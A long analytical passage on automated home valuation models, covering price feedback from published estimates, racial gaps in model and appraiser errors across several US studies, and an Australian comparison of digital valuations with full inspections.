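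Fu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from simulations. Disturbances faded because each effect was smaller than one-for-one and because averaging over several comparable homes let opposite errors cancel. They checked this against data from the start of the pandemic. After the national emergency declaration of March 2020, some zip codes temporarily had higher prices than local conditions explained, and others had lower prices. If feedback sustained such errors, the gap between the two groups should have lasted or grown, but it disappeared within a few months.

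This is good evidence against lasting effects from one-time shocks, but a model can also make the same error every time it is retrained. Suppose it repeatedly values one type of home 5% above the prices in its training data, and sale prices move 15% of the way toward the estimates. The estimates would settle at 5.9% above what the homes would have sold for without published estimates, because 5%/(1 − 0.15) = 5.9%. If prices moved 50% of the way, the estimates would settle at 10% above. In both cases the measured error would remain 5%, because sale prices would have risen too.

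Malik and Manzoor build their theory on this gap between measured and actual error. If an estimate is 10% too high and reliance is 15%, the sale price rises by 1.5% and the model appears to be off by about 8.5%. The platform then reports better accuracy, which encourages people to rely more on the estimates and shrinks the measured error further. In the theory, this continues until prices match the estimates exactly and neither has any connection to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

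The data do not show that this happens. Malik and Manzoor state that their evidence supports the model's assumptions but does not confirm its mechanism. The extreme outcome also requires buyers and sellers to accept the reported accuracy at face value, and a reliance of 15% is far below complete trust. The theory does not conflict with Fu and colleagues' findings, because Malik and Manzoor agree that an error in one home's price fades and question only whether the platform can still measure its own accuracy.

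Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, assume that no home sells below its published estimate, and they reach a more alarming result. Under this assumption, overvalued homes sell at the estimate and undervalued homes at their true value, so even unbiased errors raise the average price. Errors of 7% would raise it by 2.8% before any feedback. But the assumption requires a permanent seller's market. It also implies that an overestimate of $10,000 adds the full $10,000 to a home's price, whereas Malik and Manzoor found that it adds $1,500.

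Feedback may be stronger in thin markets than these studies suggest. When a model averages three comparable sales instead of thirty, one unusual price has ten times the weight. Yu, cited by Fu and colleagues, found that people rely more on Zillow's estimate when information about a home is harder to process. Rural and unusual homes would fit that description, but evidence from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh cannot show how large the effect is for them.

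## Why model errors are larger in majority-Black neighborhoods

In Atlanta and Memphis, AVMs' average errors relative to price were more than twice as large in majority-Black neighborhoods as in majority-White ones. AVMs generally do not use race as an input, and some housing researchers have hoped they would avoid the bias critics see in human appraisals, but a model that ignores race can still be less accurate in some neighborhoods than in others. The four explanations of AVM errors suggest different remedies for this gap, but none of the remedies would help if the sale prices themselves reflect discrimination.

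### The Urban Institute studies

In December 2020, the Urban Institute reported that AVMs made larger errors relative to sale price in majority-Black neighborhoods in the three cities it studied, according to the trade publication MReport. A follow-up, *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021), attributed the gap to lower sale prices in those neighborhoods. DS News reported that errors in dollars were larger in majority-White neighborhoods, but a $15,000 error is 13% of a $115,000 price and less than 4% of a $415,000 price.

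Lower prices alone do not explain the gap, because percentage errors would be equal if dollar errors shrank in proportion to price. Dollar errors may shrink less than that partly because repairs cost about the same in both kinds of neighborhood. A $15,000 roof is about 12% of the average home value in the majority-Black neighborhoods of Atlanta and Memphis, but less than 5% in the majority-White ones.

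The institute studied the subject again in *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022). The most detailed analysis is in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024). *Racial Disparities* compared values from an AVM, whose provider chose to remain anonymous, with the prices of about 62,600 single-family homes sold in Atlanta and Memphis in 2018. It classed census tracts as majority-Black or majority-White if more than half of their households were Black or White, respectively, and left out the other tracts.

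The mean absolute percentage error was 36.3% in majority-Black neighborhoods and 13.8% in majority-White ones. The gap existed as early as 2009, when the figures in Atlanta were 64% and 24%.

Zhu and colleagues did not find systematic undervaluation. In majority-Black neighborhoods, the average signed error stayed near zero in Atlanta and slightly below zero in Memphis, and it was not consistently higher or lower than in majority-White neighborhoods in either city. Other researchers sometimes cite the institute's work as if it had found undervaluation. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), for example, credits the 2020 study with finding that models "systematically undervalue" homes in Black-majority neighborhoods, although the study's finding was about the size of the errors, not their direction.

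Errors that cancel on average can still harm individual owners. Suppose a lender will lend 80% of a home's value, and a model values two $130,000 homes at $91,000 and $169,000. The first owner can borrow only $72,800 instead of $104,000. The second can borrow $135,200, which is more than the home would sell for.

### Testing the four explanations

Zhu and colleagues used a regression to test which differences between neighborhoods were associated with larger errors. The gap in errors was 21.0 percentage points when they controlled only for differences between counties. It fell to 4.8 points when they controlled for home value, and to 4.0 when they added the spread of home values and ages within each neighborhood. Adding other neighborhood conditions reduced it to 3.6, and adding ratings of exterior condition reduced it to 3.5.

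The same regression can show roughly how much of the gap is associated with each factor. The last column of the table shows each factor's coefficient multiplied by the difference in that factor's average between the two kinds of neighborhood. The regression uses logarithms of home value, income and number of households, so for these factors the difference is between the logarithms of the averages.

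| Factor | Majority-Black | Majority-White | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average home value | $127,756 | $329,443 | 9.5 |
| Spread of home values in the neighborhood | 43.2% | 34.4% | 3.7 |
| Median household income | $46,198 | $92,312 | 2.9 |
| Households in the neighborhood | 2,320 | 2,630 | 0.6 |
| Homes in poor exterior condition | 45.8% | 34.0% | 0.3 |
| Gentrifying neighborhoods | 7.5% | 2.1% | 0.1 |
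| Homes sold per year (turnover) | 8.8% | 7.5% | −0.3 |
| Majority race, with all else equal | | | 3.5 |

These figures add up to about 20 points, close to the measured gap of 21.0.

A simple shortage of sales cannot be the cause, because turnover was slightly higher in majority-Black neighborhoods. Based on the average numbers of households in the table, there were about 204 sales a year in a majority-Black neighborhood and 197 in a majority-White one. Distressed sales, such as foreclosures, made up 15.7% of sales in majority-Black neighborhoods and 5.0% in majority-White ones. Excluding them leaves about 172 and 187 sales, which is still a small difference. Each extra percentage point of turnover lowered the error by 0.23 points.

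The spread of home values is ambiguous evidence for the shortage explanation. A varied neighborhood has fewer good comparables for each home, and each extra percentage point of spread raised the error by 0.42 points. Jiang and Zhang also found more dispersed prices in mostly Black zip codes. But the spread could equally reflect differences in condition that are missing from the model's data. The measure also divides by each home's own value, so a few very cheap sales would raise both the spread and the percentage error.

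The direct evidence on condition comes from ratings of roofs, yards, driveways and debris that the company CAPE Analytics makes from aerial images. Errors were 4.35 points larger for homes rated poor, and 2.7 points larger for homes rated fair, than for similar homes rated good. Condition accounts for little of the racial gap in the table because the mix of ratings was too similar in the two kinds of neighborhood.

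This probably understates the importance of condition. Aerial images cannot show interior problems such as a ruined kitchen, although Zhu and colleagues found in a national survey that interior and exterior problems are correlated (0.67). The control for home value also absorbs part of the effect, since a house in poor condition sells for less.

The signed errors don't show the model overvaluing homes in cheap neighborhoods, as it would if the training objective pulled estimates toward a citywide average. This may be because the model's inputs include each home's location, so it can predict lower values in cheap neighborhoods. The objective could still pull estimates toward the average within each neighborhood, causing the model to overvalue the worst homes and undervalue the best. Those errors would roughly cancel in the signed average, and they would be larger where home values vary more,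 as they do in the majority-Black neighborhoods.

The fourth explanation, that sold homes are unrepresentative of other homes, is hard to test with data on sold homes. Gentrification offers a partial test because prices in a gentrifying area can rise too fast for a model trained on past sales to predict accurately. Errors were 2.2 points larger in gentrifying neighborhoods, but there were too few of these neighborhoods to explain much of the gap. A neighborhood's share of distressed sales had almost no effect in the regression.

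Home value, the largest item in the table, is the hardest to interpret. Part of its effect is automatic, because a price that is low by chance raises the percentage error. And if discrimination lowered prices in majority-Black neighborhoods, controlling for home value removes from the estimated gap one of the ways discrimination increases errors. The 21.0-point gap is the difference in accuracy that owners face, while the 3.5-point gap compares homes of equal value in otherwise similar neighborhoods. Neither gap measures the effect of discrimination. The regression explains only 14% of the variation in errors between homes.

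### Extreme errors and the race-switching exercise

A few extreme errors may account for much of the gap. In majority-Black neighborhoods, the absolute errors had a standard deviation of 58.0%. If the signed errors had been normally distributed around zero with the same mean absolute size, the standard deviation of the absolute errors would have been about 27%. The published mean and standard deviation would fit, for example, 96% of homes being off by 24.5% and the other 4% by 320%. The median error would then be a third lower than the mean.

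A model cannot undervalue a home by more than 100%, so an error of 320% must be an overvaluation, such as a value of $126,000 for a house that sold for $30,000. The house may have been derelict, in which case the model failed to account for its condition. The price may also have been recorded incorrectly or discounted for a relative, and the researchers' filters failed to catch it. Errors in majority-White neighborhoods had a heavy tail too, with a standard deviation of 24.5%, so the median error would be lower than the mean in both groups. The gap between the medians could be much smaller than the gap between the means.

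Zhu and colleagues also trained boosted trees to predict the size of the AVM's error from the same factors. For test homes in majority-Black neighborhoods, they changed only the neighborhood's recorded majority race, to White. The average predicted error fell from 36.2% to 31.2%. They treat this 5.0-percentage-point drop as an upper bound on the racial disparity and suggest that historic racism could be a key factor behind it.

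Changing a label in the data does not show what would have happened if a neighborhood's history had been different. The trees learned how errors differed between majority-Black and majority-White neighborhoods among homes with similar records. If interior condition also differed between these neighborhoods, the estimated effect of race would include the effect of condition. The exercise also requires extrapolation, because many of the relabeled homes were cheap and in low-income areas, and majority-White neighborhoods probably had few homes like them.

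The intermediate results are also puzzling. Switching a random 60% of the labels should produce about 60% of the full drop, or 3.0 points, but the reported drop was 4.4 points. This could happen if the switches accumulated from one step to the next, which would not affect the result for the full switch.

### Why Veros found no gap

Veros, which sells an AVM called VeroVALUE to lenders, tested its own model and reported no evidence of racial bias. Veros economists Agrawal and Fox compared VeroVALUE's estimates with December 2021 sale prices in 50 Chicago ZIP codes, whose Black population shares ranged from under 1% to over 95%. The study appears in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models 2023* (Bozorgi, 2023), a letter from the company's chief executive to US regulators.

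The median error in each ZIP code was between 1.7% and 4.0%. In a regression that controlled for the age and size of homes, vacancies and sales, the predicted median error was only 0.03 percentage points lower in an all-Black ZIP code than in an all-White one. The share of homes sold was the only statistically significant factor. Each extra percentage point lowered the median error by about 0.05 points, so a shortage of sales seems to make this model less accurate, whatever the race of the residents.

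Neither study found systematic undervaluation in majority-Black areas, but Bozorgi's letter contains evidence of a racial difference in large errors. The share of homes that VeroVALUE overvalued by more than 15% rose from 5.7% in ZIP codes with no Black residents to 7.1% in those where half the residents were Black. If the trend continued linearly, the share would reach 8.5% in an all-Black ZIP code. Agrawal and Fox did not count this as bias because they were looking for undervaluation in minority areas and overvaluation in White ones. However, overvaluation can lead a buyer to pay or borrow too much.

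Such cases have little effect on a median error, so the choice of statistic explains some of the conflict between the studies, but probably not most of it. Even if the additional large overvaluations in an all-Black ZIP code averaged 100%, they would raise the mean error by only about 2.8 percentage points, far less than the gap in Atlanta and Memphis.

The timing of the estimates could matter more. Veros used estimates from immediately before each sale, when most of the homes were probably on the market. Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* warns that most AVMs can see the listing price by then and can easily use it to predict the contract price. VeroVALUE's typical error of 2.4% is close to Zillow's for listed homes and far below Zillow's for unlisted ones. An asking price reflects what the seller and agent know about a home's condition, so using it could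 remove a racial gap in errors that would reappear when an owner refinances an unlisted home. In 2025, Veros announced research arguing that whether a test is representative depends on when it takes place and how much information the AVM can use.

Coverage is another possible reason. VeroVALUE combines several models and may return no value when they disagree strongly. If they disagree more often in majority-Black neighborhoods, the median error leaves out more of the hard cases there. Comparing hit rates by neighborhood would show whether this happens, but Agrawal and Fox analyzed only the median error and the shares of large overvaluations and undervaluations.

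The choice of city is a less likely explanation. Veros (2022) extended the test to Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, and reported that the share of homes undervalued by more than 15% was not correlated with the Black or Hispanic share of the population. In the Urban Institute's Atlanta data, errors in majority-Black neighborhoods were larger but averaged near zero, so large undervaluations and large overvaluations should both have been more common there. Different models or data therefore seem to have led to different results for the same city.

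In National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, Agrawal attributed the difference between the Veros and Urban Institute results to their use of different models. Veros has a commercial interest in a favorable result because it recommends its automated valuation model (AVM) as a check on biased appraisals. The Urban Institute's result is hard to check because nobody outside the project knows which AVM it tested. A more informative test would run both models on the same unlisted homes and report medians, means and hit rates for each kind of neighborhood.

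### How much the choice of model matters

A test in San Antonio, Texas, suggests that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how their predictions vary with race and ethnicity. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, trained six models on data for 232,057 homes. Race and ethnicity were not inputs, but the models could use neighborhood statistics correlated with them, such as unemployment and the share of homes rented.

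The researchers measured how strongly predictions depended on whether a neighborhood was majority non-Hispanic White. On one of their scales, where zero means no dependence, a random forest scored 0.40 and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, scored 0.07, although their prediction errors were almost the same (0.077 and 0.074). The actual outcomes scored only 0.03, so differences in outcomes do not explain most of the dependence in the random forest's predictions.

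Almajed and colleagues then tried two corrections. Removing correlations with race and ethnicity from the inputs before training brought no clear improvement overall. Adding a fairness constraint during training improved the median score by about 23% on measures of whether predictions differed between groups, but by only 6% on measures of whether they differed between groups among homes with the same actual outcome. Prediction error changed little on average.

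The constraint worsened the score of TabNet, another neural network, from 0.20 to 0.49 on the scale above. A lender therefore can't assume that a standard fairness correction will work and would need to test the corrected model.

These results have limited bearing on errors in home value estimates. The models predicted the yearly percentage change in the local assessor's valuation, not a sale price. Only 5,893 of the homes were in majority-Black neighborhoods, so most of the evidence concerns ethnicity rather than race. Almajed and colleagues also cite earlier work that found relatively little bias in Zillow's estimates.

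### The legacy of redlining

In the 1930s, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government agency, graded neighborhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk and colored the lowest grade red on its maps. The grades depended partly on race. In 1939, one Los Angeles area with ten Black homeowning families received a red grade "solely on account of racial hazards", according to its file. It would otherwise have received the next grade up. Redlining now refers to the denial of credit to such areas.

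*To Err Is Automated* (Neal, Perry and Zhu) compared redlining maps with the errors automated valuation models made on 2018 sales in Atlanta. The mean error was 43.1% in majority-Black neighborhoods that had been redlined, 31.1% in all majority-Black neighborhoods, and 12.5% in majority-White ones. After controlling for home value and other factors, errors were 5.7 percentage points larger in redlined areas, or $8,453 on a home that sold for $148,296.

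They also report that, with other factors held constant, home prices were 49.3% lower in redlined areas and 64.2% lower in majority-Black neighborhoods. Neal and colleagues call the first figure an undervaluation, but it is a difference in sale prices, not in AVM error, and a model could predict those low prices without error.

Redlining could affect AVM errors through its effect on housing. Where owners could not get loans, some repaired and improved their homes less than others did, which could have made the condition of homes vary more in ways that property records don't show. The maps are not proof of this, because the agency that drew them often gave low grades to areas that already had older houses and poorer residents, so some of today's difference might exist even without the maps.

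Veros reached a different conclusion in Los Angeles County, in a second study included in Bozorgi's letter. Agrawal and Fox compared VeroVALUE's estimates for homes on either side of four boundaries between redlined areas and areas with the second-best grade. Most homes were within two or three blocks of the boundary. After accounting for features such as floor area, lot size and fireplaces, they found no significant difference between the two sides.

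That study compared the model's estimates with each other, not with sale prices, so it did not measure errors. VeroVALUE uses comparable sales from both sides of a nearby boundary, so its estimates would probably change smoothly across the line even if actual prices jumped there. The samples were also small. At one boundary, with 97 homes on each side, the reported significance level implies that the data could not rule out a difference of about 6% in either direction. The Los Angeles result is therefore compatible with larger errors in Atlanta's redlined areas.

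### When the sale price is part of the problem

All of these error rates are calculated as if the sale price were the correct value. Suppose a house would sell for $200,000 in a mostly White neighborhood but sells for $154,000 in a majority-Black one solely because of discrimination. An AVM that values it at $154,000 reproduces that discount but has no measured error, while one that values it at $200,000 appears to be 30% too high.

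Howell (2023) argues that market values reflect decades of unequal treatment, in which governments and the housing industry invested far more in White communities. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish what a property will sell for from its "true value" and say that a history of racism can make the two very different. But nobody observes the price a house would have had without that history.

Researchers have tried to estimate the discount by comparing similar homes and neighborhoods. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* summarizes the best-known attempt, the think tank's own 2018 study. The study found that median home values were 55% lower in majority-Black census tracts than in White ones. The difference fell to 23% after adjusting for features of the homes and neighborhoods, including school test scores and access to shops. Brookings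 estimated the loss at $48,000 per home and $156 billion in total.

Pinto and Peter of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, reproduced the 23% figure and argued that it mostly reflects residents' social and economic status. The table shows how the estimate depends on the controls used.

| Analysis | Main controls | Estimated discount |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Features of homes and neighborhoods | 23% |
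| AEI | Same, with tracts grouped by income | 16% |
| AEI | Income groups and share of single-mother households | 9% |
| AEI | Original controls plus credit-risk score | 13% |
| AEI | Same, plus share of mortgages with one borrower | 8% |
| Brookings | Original controls plus a loan ratio and one-borrower share | 15–16% |

Brookings replied that the first two AEI estimates left out tracts with incomes below 70% or above 110% of the metropolitan median, and so ignored poor Black neighborhoods and rich White ones. When Brookings grouped all tracts by income, the discount was at least 14% in every group. It also objected that the one-borrower share is a stand-in for race, because 70% of approved Black mortgage applicants had no co-applicant, compared with 50% of White ones. It called the credit-risk score opaque because outsiders do not know how Equifax calculates it.

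American Banker's *In Debate Over Appraisal Bias, Rival Researchers Clash Over Key Data* (2023) reported an AEI claim that adjusting for the credit-risk score alone reduces the discount to 0.3%, compared with 13% in the earlier exchange. Rothwell and Perry (2022), in *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes*, still estimated the discount at 21 to 23% and attributed only a fraction of it to appraisal bias.

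Both sides have a reasonable case on whether to control for credit scores. Neighborhoods with high scores may have better-kept homes and other advantages that are not in the Brookings data, in which case leaving the scores out exaggerates the discount. But past discrimination in jobs and lending also lowered credit scores, so including them can hide part of that discrimination's effect. More data on the same variables would not settle which problem is larger.

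A comparison with Hispanic neighborhoods gives some support to Brookings's interpretation. When its researchers added the Hispanic population share, household income and college education to the model, the estimated discount was 3% for Hispanic neighborhoods but remained 23% for majority-Black ones. If income and education were the main reason for the discount, the discount should have shrunk in both. This is not direct evidence of discrimination, since the two kinds of neighborhood could differ in other ways.

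Even a precise estimate of the discount would not justify an AVM provider adding it back to every value. A lender that valued the house in the example at $200,000 and lent 80% of that would have a $160,000 loan on a home that would sell for $154,000. A buyer who relied on the higher figure could overpay by $46,000. If an assessor used it, the owner's tax bill would rise by 30% with no increase in the home's sale price.

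## Whether human appraisers do better

When a model returns no value or a doubtful one, lenders often send an appraiser, assuming that people do better where models fail. An appraiser can see a leaking roof that the county records omit, but still has to infer the home's value from the same few local sales.

### How an appraiser reaches a value

Most US home appraisers work much as a comparable-sales model does, but they usually visit the home first, and they use judgment to choose, adjust and weigh the comparables. *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) working paper, covers 7.5 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2019. On average, appraisers used about five comparables 0.83 miles away and made adjustments equal to about 10% of the price.

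No formula sets the weights an appraiser gives to comparable sales. Suppose a home is under contract for $250,000, and the adjusted prices of three comparables are $240,000, $245,000 and $255,000. An appraiser could defensibly weight all three equally and get $246,667, which is below the contract price, or decide that the $240,000 sale is a poor match, split the weight equally between the other two, and get exactly $250,000.

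Appraisers have a lot of room for such choices. Freddie Mac's *Racial and Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2021) covers 12.75 million purchase appraisals submitted to the company, which buys mortgages from lenders. The highest and lowest adjusted comparables in an appraisal differed by an average of about $42,000, or 12% of the average contract price. Comparables tend to be less alike in a thin market, so the range there is probably wider.

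### How the contract price affects appraisals

In the FHFA data, more than 99% of appraisers had seen the contract price. They valued the property above that price in 63.1% of cases, exactly at it in 28.6% and below it in 8.3%. Unbiased estimates made without knowing the price should fall below it roughly half the time.

Appraisers have reasons to avoid valuing a property below its contract price. A lender bases the loan on the lower of the appraisal and the contract price, so a high appraisal changes little, but a low one can force the buyer to find a larger down payment, renegotiate or abandon the purchase.

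Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, measured the effect on 8,533 foreclosed homes owned by Fannie Mae, the other large company that buys US mortgages. Two appraisers valued each home within six months, and nobody altered it in between. The first worked before there was a contract, and the second knew the contract price. After adjusting for local price changes, the second appraisals were 4.2% higher on average. According to Real Estate Decoded's *Your Lender's Appraisal is Likely 4% Too High*, a blog post about the study, 45% of the first appraisals reached the contract price, compared with 93% of the second.

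The informed appraisers chose more expensive comparables, adjusted them upward more and gave the higher ones more weight. In a later paper, *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019) identified the weights as the main source of bias. Appraisers were also more likely to bias values for loan officers and real estate brokers they worked with often.

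Some appraisers also seem to alter the facts. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* compares different descriptions that the same appraiser gave of the same comparable. Some appraisers appeared to under-report its features when the contract price of the home they were valuing exceeded an AVM's estimate. By making a comparable look smaller or plainer than it is, an appraiser can justify a larger upward adjustment to its price.

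Foreclosed homes are unusual, and the two appraisers had different clients. Fannie Mae hired the first to help market the home, while the second appraised it for the buyer's mortgage. Some of the 4.2% may therefore have other causes. But Eriksen and colleagues found similar patterns in how appraisers chose, adjusted and weighted comparables in about 3.75 million other purchase appraisals.

Comparing purchase appraisals with sale prices greatly exaggerates the appraisals' accuracy, because an appraiser who simply repeats the contract price has no measured error, even if the buyer overpaid by 10%. AVM tests have a similar flaw when the model can use the asking price, but the asking price is only the seller's starting point, while the contract price is usually the sale price.

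### Low appraisals in Black and Latino neighborhoods

Most purchase appraisals are at or above the contract price, so research on racial disparities focuses on those that fall below it. Freddie Mac found that appraisals were below the contract price for 12.5% of homes in majority-Black census tracts and 15.4% in majority-Latino tracts, compared with 7.4% in White tracts.

The distance to comparables did not explain the gap, since comparables were closer on average in majority-Black tracts (0.82 miles) than in White tracts (1.40 miles). Overpayment by Black buyers did not explain it either, because Freddie Mac compared repeat sales of the same homes and estimated that Black buyers had paid only 0.05% more than White buyers since 2008.

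Freddie Mac also tested 934 appraisers individually and found that 54% gave low values significantly more often in Black tracts than in White ones. But the test included only appraisers with at least ten low appraisals in each kind of tract. This excluded anyone who rarely gave low values in Black tracts, so the 54% does not apply to the whole profession.

FedFin (2021), a policy-analysis firm, objected that Freddie Mac's study "provides no guide to either causation or cure." The study reported preliminary models with controls, but most of its results were simple averages. Freddie Mac adopted a fuller modeling approach in *Racial & Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2022), partly in response to feedback.

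The FHFA paper has more detailed controls. Before any controls, low appraisals were about 5.4 percentage points more frequent in a tract where half the residents were African American than in one with no African American residents. That gap is 66% of the overall rate of 8.3%. When Grodzicki and colleagues controlled for features of the home, the comparables, the individual appraiser, the neighborhood and local price trends, the gap fell to 1.9 points, or 23% of the overall rate. Neighborhood characteristics such as income and home ownership accounted for about half of the reduction, and differences between appraisers for more than a quarter.

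The remaining gap could still reflect recent neighborhood changes that are missing from the data. Grodzicki and colleagues therefore used each tract's African American population share in 1970 to predict its current share, then estimated the gap using only the predicted share. The gap was 1.1 points, or 13%. This method assumes that the 1970 share affects today's appraisals only through the current racial makeup. It would fail if historically Black neighborhoods also had lasting differences that matter to appraisers but are not reflected in the data or the contract price.

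The effect depended on how much local information appraisers had. In a half African American tract, the estimated gap was about 1.25 points if there were few recent appraisals and 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, if there were many. The effect also largely disappeared when appraisers had worked in the tract before, but general experience made no difference. Grodzicki and colleagues conclude that appraisers probably use a neighborhood's racial makeup as a substitute for information they lack, which economists call statistical discrimination. The researchers also released another version of the paper, with the same date and figures, that attributes the effect to an "information based mechanism" and leaves the word "discrimination" out of its abstract.

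This result weakens the argument for sending hard cases to an appraiser. Appraisers seem to rely most on a neighborhood's racial makeup where recent evidence is scarce, which is also where models have the fewest sales to learn from. The choice of appraiser matters, because those with local experience appear to avoid much of this problem.

Informed appraisals tend to be too high, so one below the contract price may be closer to market value and may help the buyer negotiate. Even in majority-Black tracts, 87.5% of appraisals matched or exceeded the contract price, far more than blind estimates would. The gap could therefore mean that appraisers are less willing to raise a value to match the contract price in Black neighborhoods, rather than that they undervalue homes there. In that case, buyers and sellers there would still lose more deals.

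### Refinances

Most press accounts of biased appraisals concern refinances, where there is no contract price and the appraiser usually meets the owner. Some Black homeowners in California and Maryland, for example, received a much higher second appraisal after removing signs of their race and having a White person stand in for them. Individual cases like these are hard to interpret because two appraisals of the same home often differ anyway.

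Williamson and Palim (2022), in *Appraising the Appraisal*, compared 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with estimates from two of Fannie Mae's AVMs. The table shows the median difference between the appraisal and the model estimate, and how often the appraisal was at least 10% above the first model's estimate.

| Owner and neighborhood | Median difference, model 1 | Median difference, model 2 | At least 10% above model 1 |
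|---|---|---|---|
| Black owner, majority-White | −0.58% | −0.39% | 10% |
| White owner, majority-White | +0.42% | +0.65% | 16% |
| Black owner, majority-Black | −0.25% | −0.63% | 13% |
| White owner, majority-Black | +1.84% | +0.63% | 23% |

The median differences were small, and appraisals at least 10% below the model were about equally common in all four groups (12 to 14%). The clearest disparity was in high appraisals for White owners in majority-Black neighborhoods. The most common specific reason was that the appraiser used comparables from outside the immediate area when more suitable ones were closer.

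Racial bias could explain that, if appraisers treat a White owner's home as belonging to a more expensive area. So could gentrification, if White owners live on streets where prices are rising faster than the model detects. Williamson and Palim call their results "indicative of possible bias but not conclusive."

Their benchmark is also imperfect because Fannie Mae built its AVMs from a database of more than 54 million appraisals, so the models may have learned some of the appraisers' habits. The Urban Institute also found that AVM errors tend to be larger in majority-Black neighborhoods, which would produce more large differences between appraisals and AVM estimates there, in both directions. But larger errors alone would not explain why White owners got high appraisals more often than Black owners in the same kind of neighborhood.

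Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute used a different comparison and concluded that racial bias by appraisers is uncommon. AppraisersBlogs' *Racial Bias by Appraisers Is Uncommon & Not Systemic*, a trade post that agrees with them, reports that White owners' homes were valued 0.8% lower with a human appraisal than with an appraisal waiver, which lets a refinance go ahead without an appraisal. Black owners' homes were valued 1.4% lower, a disparity of 0.6 percentage points. The estimate for Black owners was imprecise, ranging from 3.2% lower to 0.3% higher.

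### Whether the appraiser's race matters

If the bias came only from White appraisers, a more diverse profession would reduce it. In *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*, Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues (2022) tested whether the bias depended on the appraiser's race, using more than 220,000 refinances by the subprime lender New Century between 2000 and 2007. They took the owner's race from loan records and inferred the appraiser's from first and last names.

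Relative to an AVM, appraisals were 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for comparable White owners, and 0.7 points lower for Hispanic owners. The discount for Black owners was 0.8 points when the appraiser was White and 0.6 when the appraiser was Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the same researchers also found few differences between male and female appraisers (Conklin, Coulson and colleagues, 2026, *Appraisal and Gender*).

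The size of the discount depends on whether the AVM was racially biased. On purchase loans, Ambrose and colleagues found that the AVM's values were about 2% too low for homes bought by Black borrowers. After they corrected the refinance benchmark for this undervaluation, the discount for Black owners rose to 3.6 points and still did not vary significantly with the appraiser's race.

The correction assumes that purchase prices equal market values, but Freddie Mac estimated that Black buyers paid about 1% more than White buyers for comparable homes between 1993 and 2007. Perhaps half of the AVM's apparent 2% shortfall could therefore come from overpayment, which would make the correction too large.

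The paper's conclusion has also changed between versions. An early abstract, quoted in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds borrower race does not affect appraiser valuation*, reported no large, systematic differences. Another version, *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Mortgage Collateral Valuation?* by Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues, reports discounts of 1.8 to 4.2 points for minority owners. The direction is consistent in the later versions, but the size of the discount depends on the method. All the loans came from one subprime lender in a period of loose regulation, and only about 3% of the appraisers were Black.

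The data also suggest that appraisals can be inflated when there is no contract price, but by less than the average ratio of appraisal to AVM value implies. That ratio was 1.09, while the average appraisal ($278,000) was only 2.6% above the average AVM value ($271,000). Dividing by a noisy estimate raises the average ratio. If a model values two $100,000 homes at $80,000 and $120,000, perfect appraisals would have ratios of 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04.

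### The Australian comparison

Cotality, a property-data company formerly called CoreLogic, published the largest recent comparison of models with full inspections. Martin (2026), in *Digital valuations rival full inspections on accuracy*, reports that it covered about 1.17 million Australian lending records over two years. The comparison used a full inspection valuation of the same property as the benchmark, rather than a sale price, and adjusted it for market changes between the two valuation dates.

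The table shows how often each method came within 10% of the benchmark. Neither a desktop valuation nor SMARTval involves a visit to the property. SMARTval combines data checks with a valuer's judgment. The last row compares full inspections of the same property by different firms.

| Method | All values | $1.5–2 million |
|---|---|---|
| AVM | 77% | 64% |
| Desktop valuation | 76% | 70% |
| SMARTval | 80% | 74% |
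| Second full inspection | 78% | 73% |

These figures measure agreement with a valuer, not accuracy. If errors follow a bell curve and are independent between valuations, two inspections that agree within 10% in 78% of cases each have a typical error of about 5.8%, and the AVM has one of about 6.0%. In the $1.5–2 million range, the same calculation gives 6.4% for inspections and 8.8% for the AVM. If inspectors share errors, perhaps because they used the same comparables or knew the same contract price, their true errors are larger than these estimates.

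Inspections did better than the model in the more expensive range, which is the closest the published results come to a thin market. But SMARTval did about as well as a second inspection, so much of the advantage may come from a valuer's judgment rather than from visiting the home. Cotality cautioned that the SMARTval sample of about 48,800 assessments was too small to show that the method is inherently more accurate.

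Lenders may also have used AVMs for homes that were easier to value. CoreLogic's *Valuation Strategy Best Practices* recommends matching the type of valuation to the risk of the loan. If lenders follow this advice, AVM values are most common for ordinary homes and low-risk loans. Each value was compared with an inspection of the same home, but the AVM row may still cover different homes from the other rows. Homes for which the model returned no value could not lower its measured accuracy, and the AVM results stop at $2 million. Homes worth between $500,000 and $1 million, where every method did well, made up 57% of the records.

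Cotality sells all three digital products, and in another paper it describes the full inspection as moving "from the default to the exception." Cotality's results support using models for ordinary homes, where most of its evidence comes from, but provide little evidence about remote or unusual ones.

### Where inspection adds information and where it adds anchoring

An inspection adds the most where the records omit or misstate something that strongly affects the price, such as a ruined interior, an extension or the floor area. In the Australian test, adding listing text and photos to a model removed most of its squared error, which suggests how valuable such information can be.

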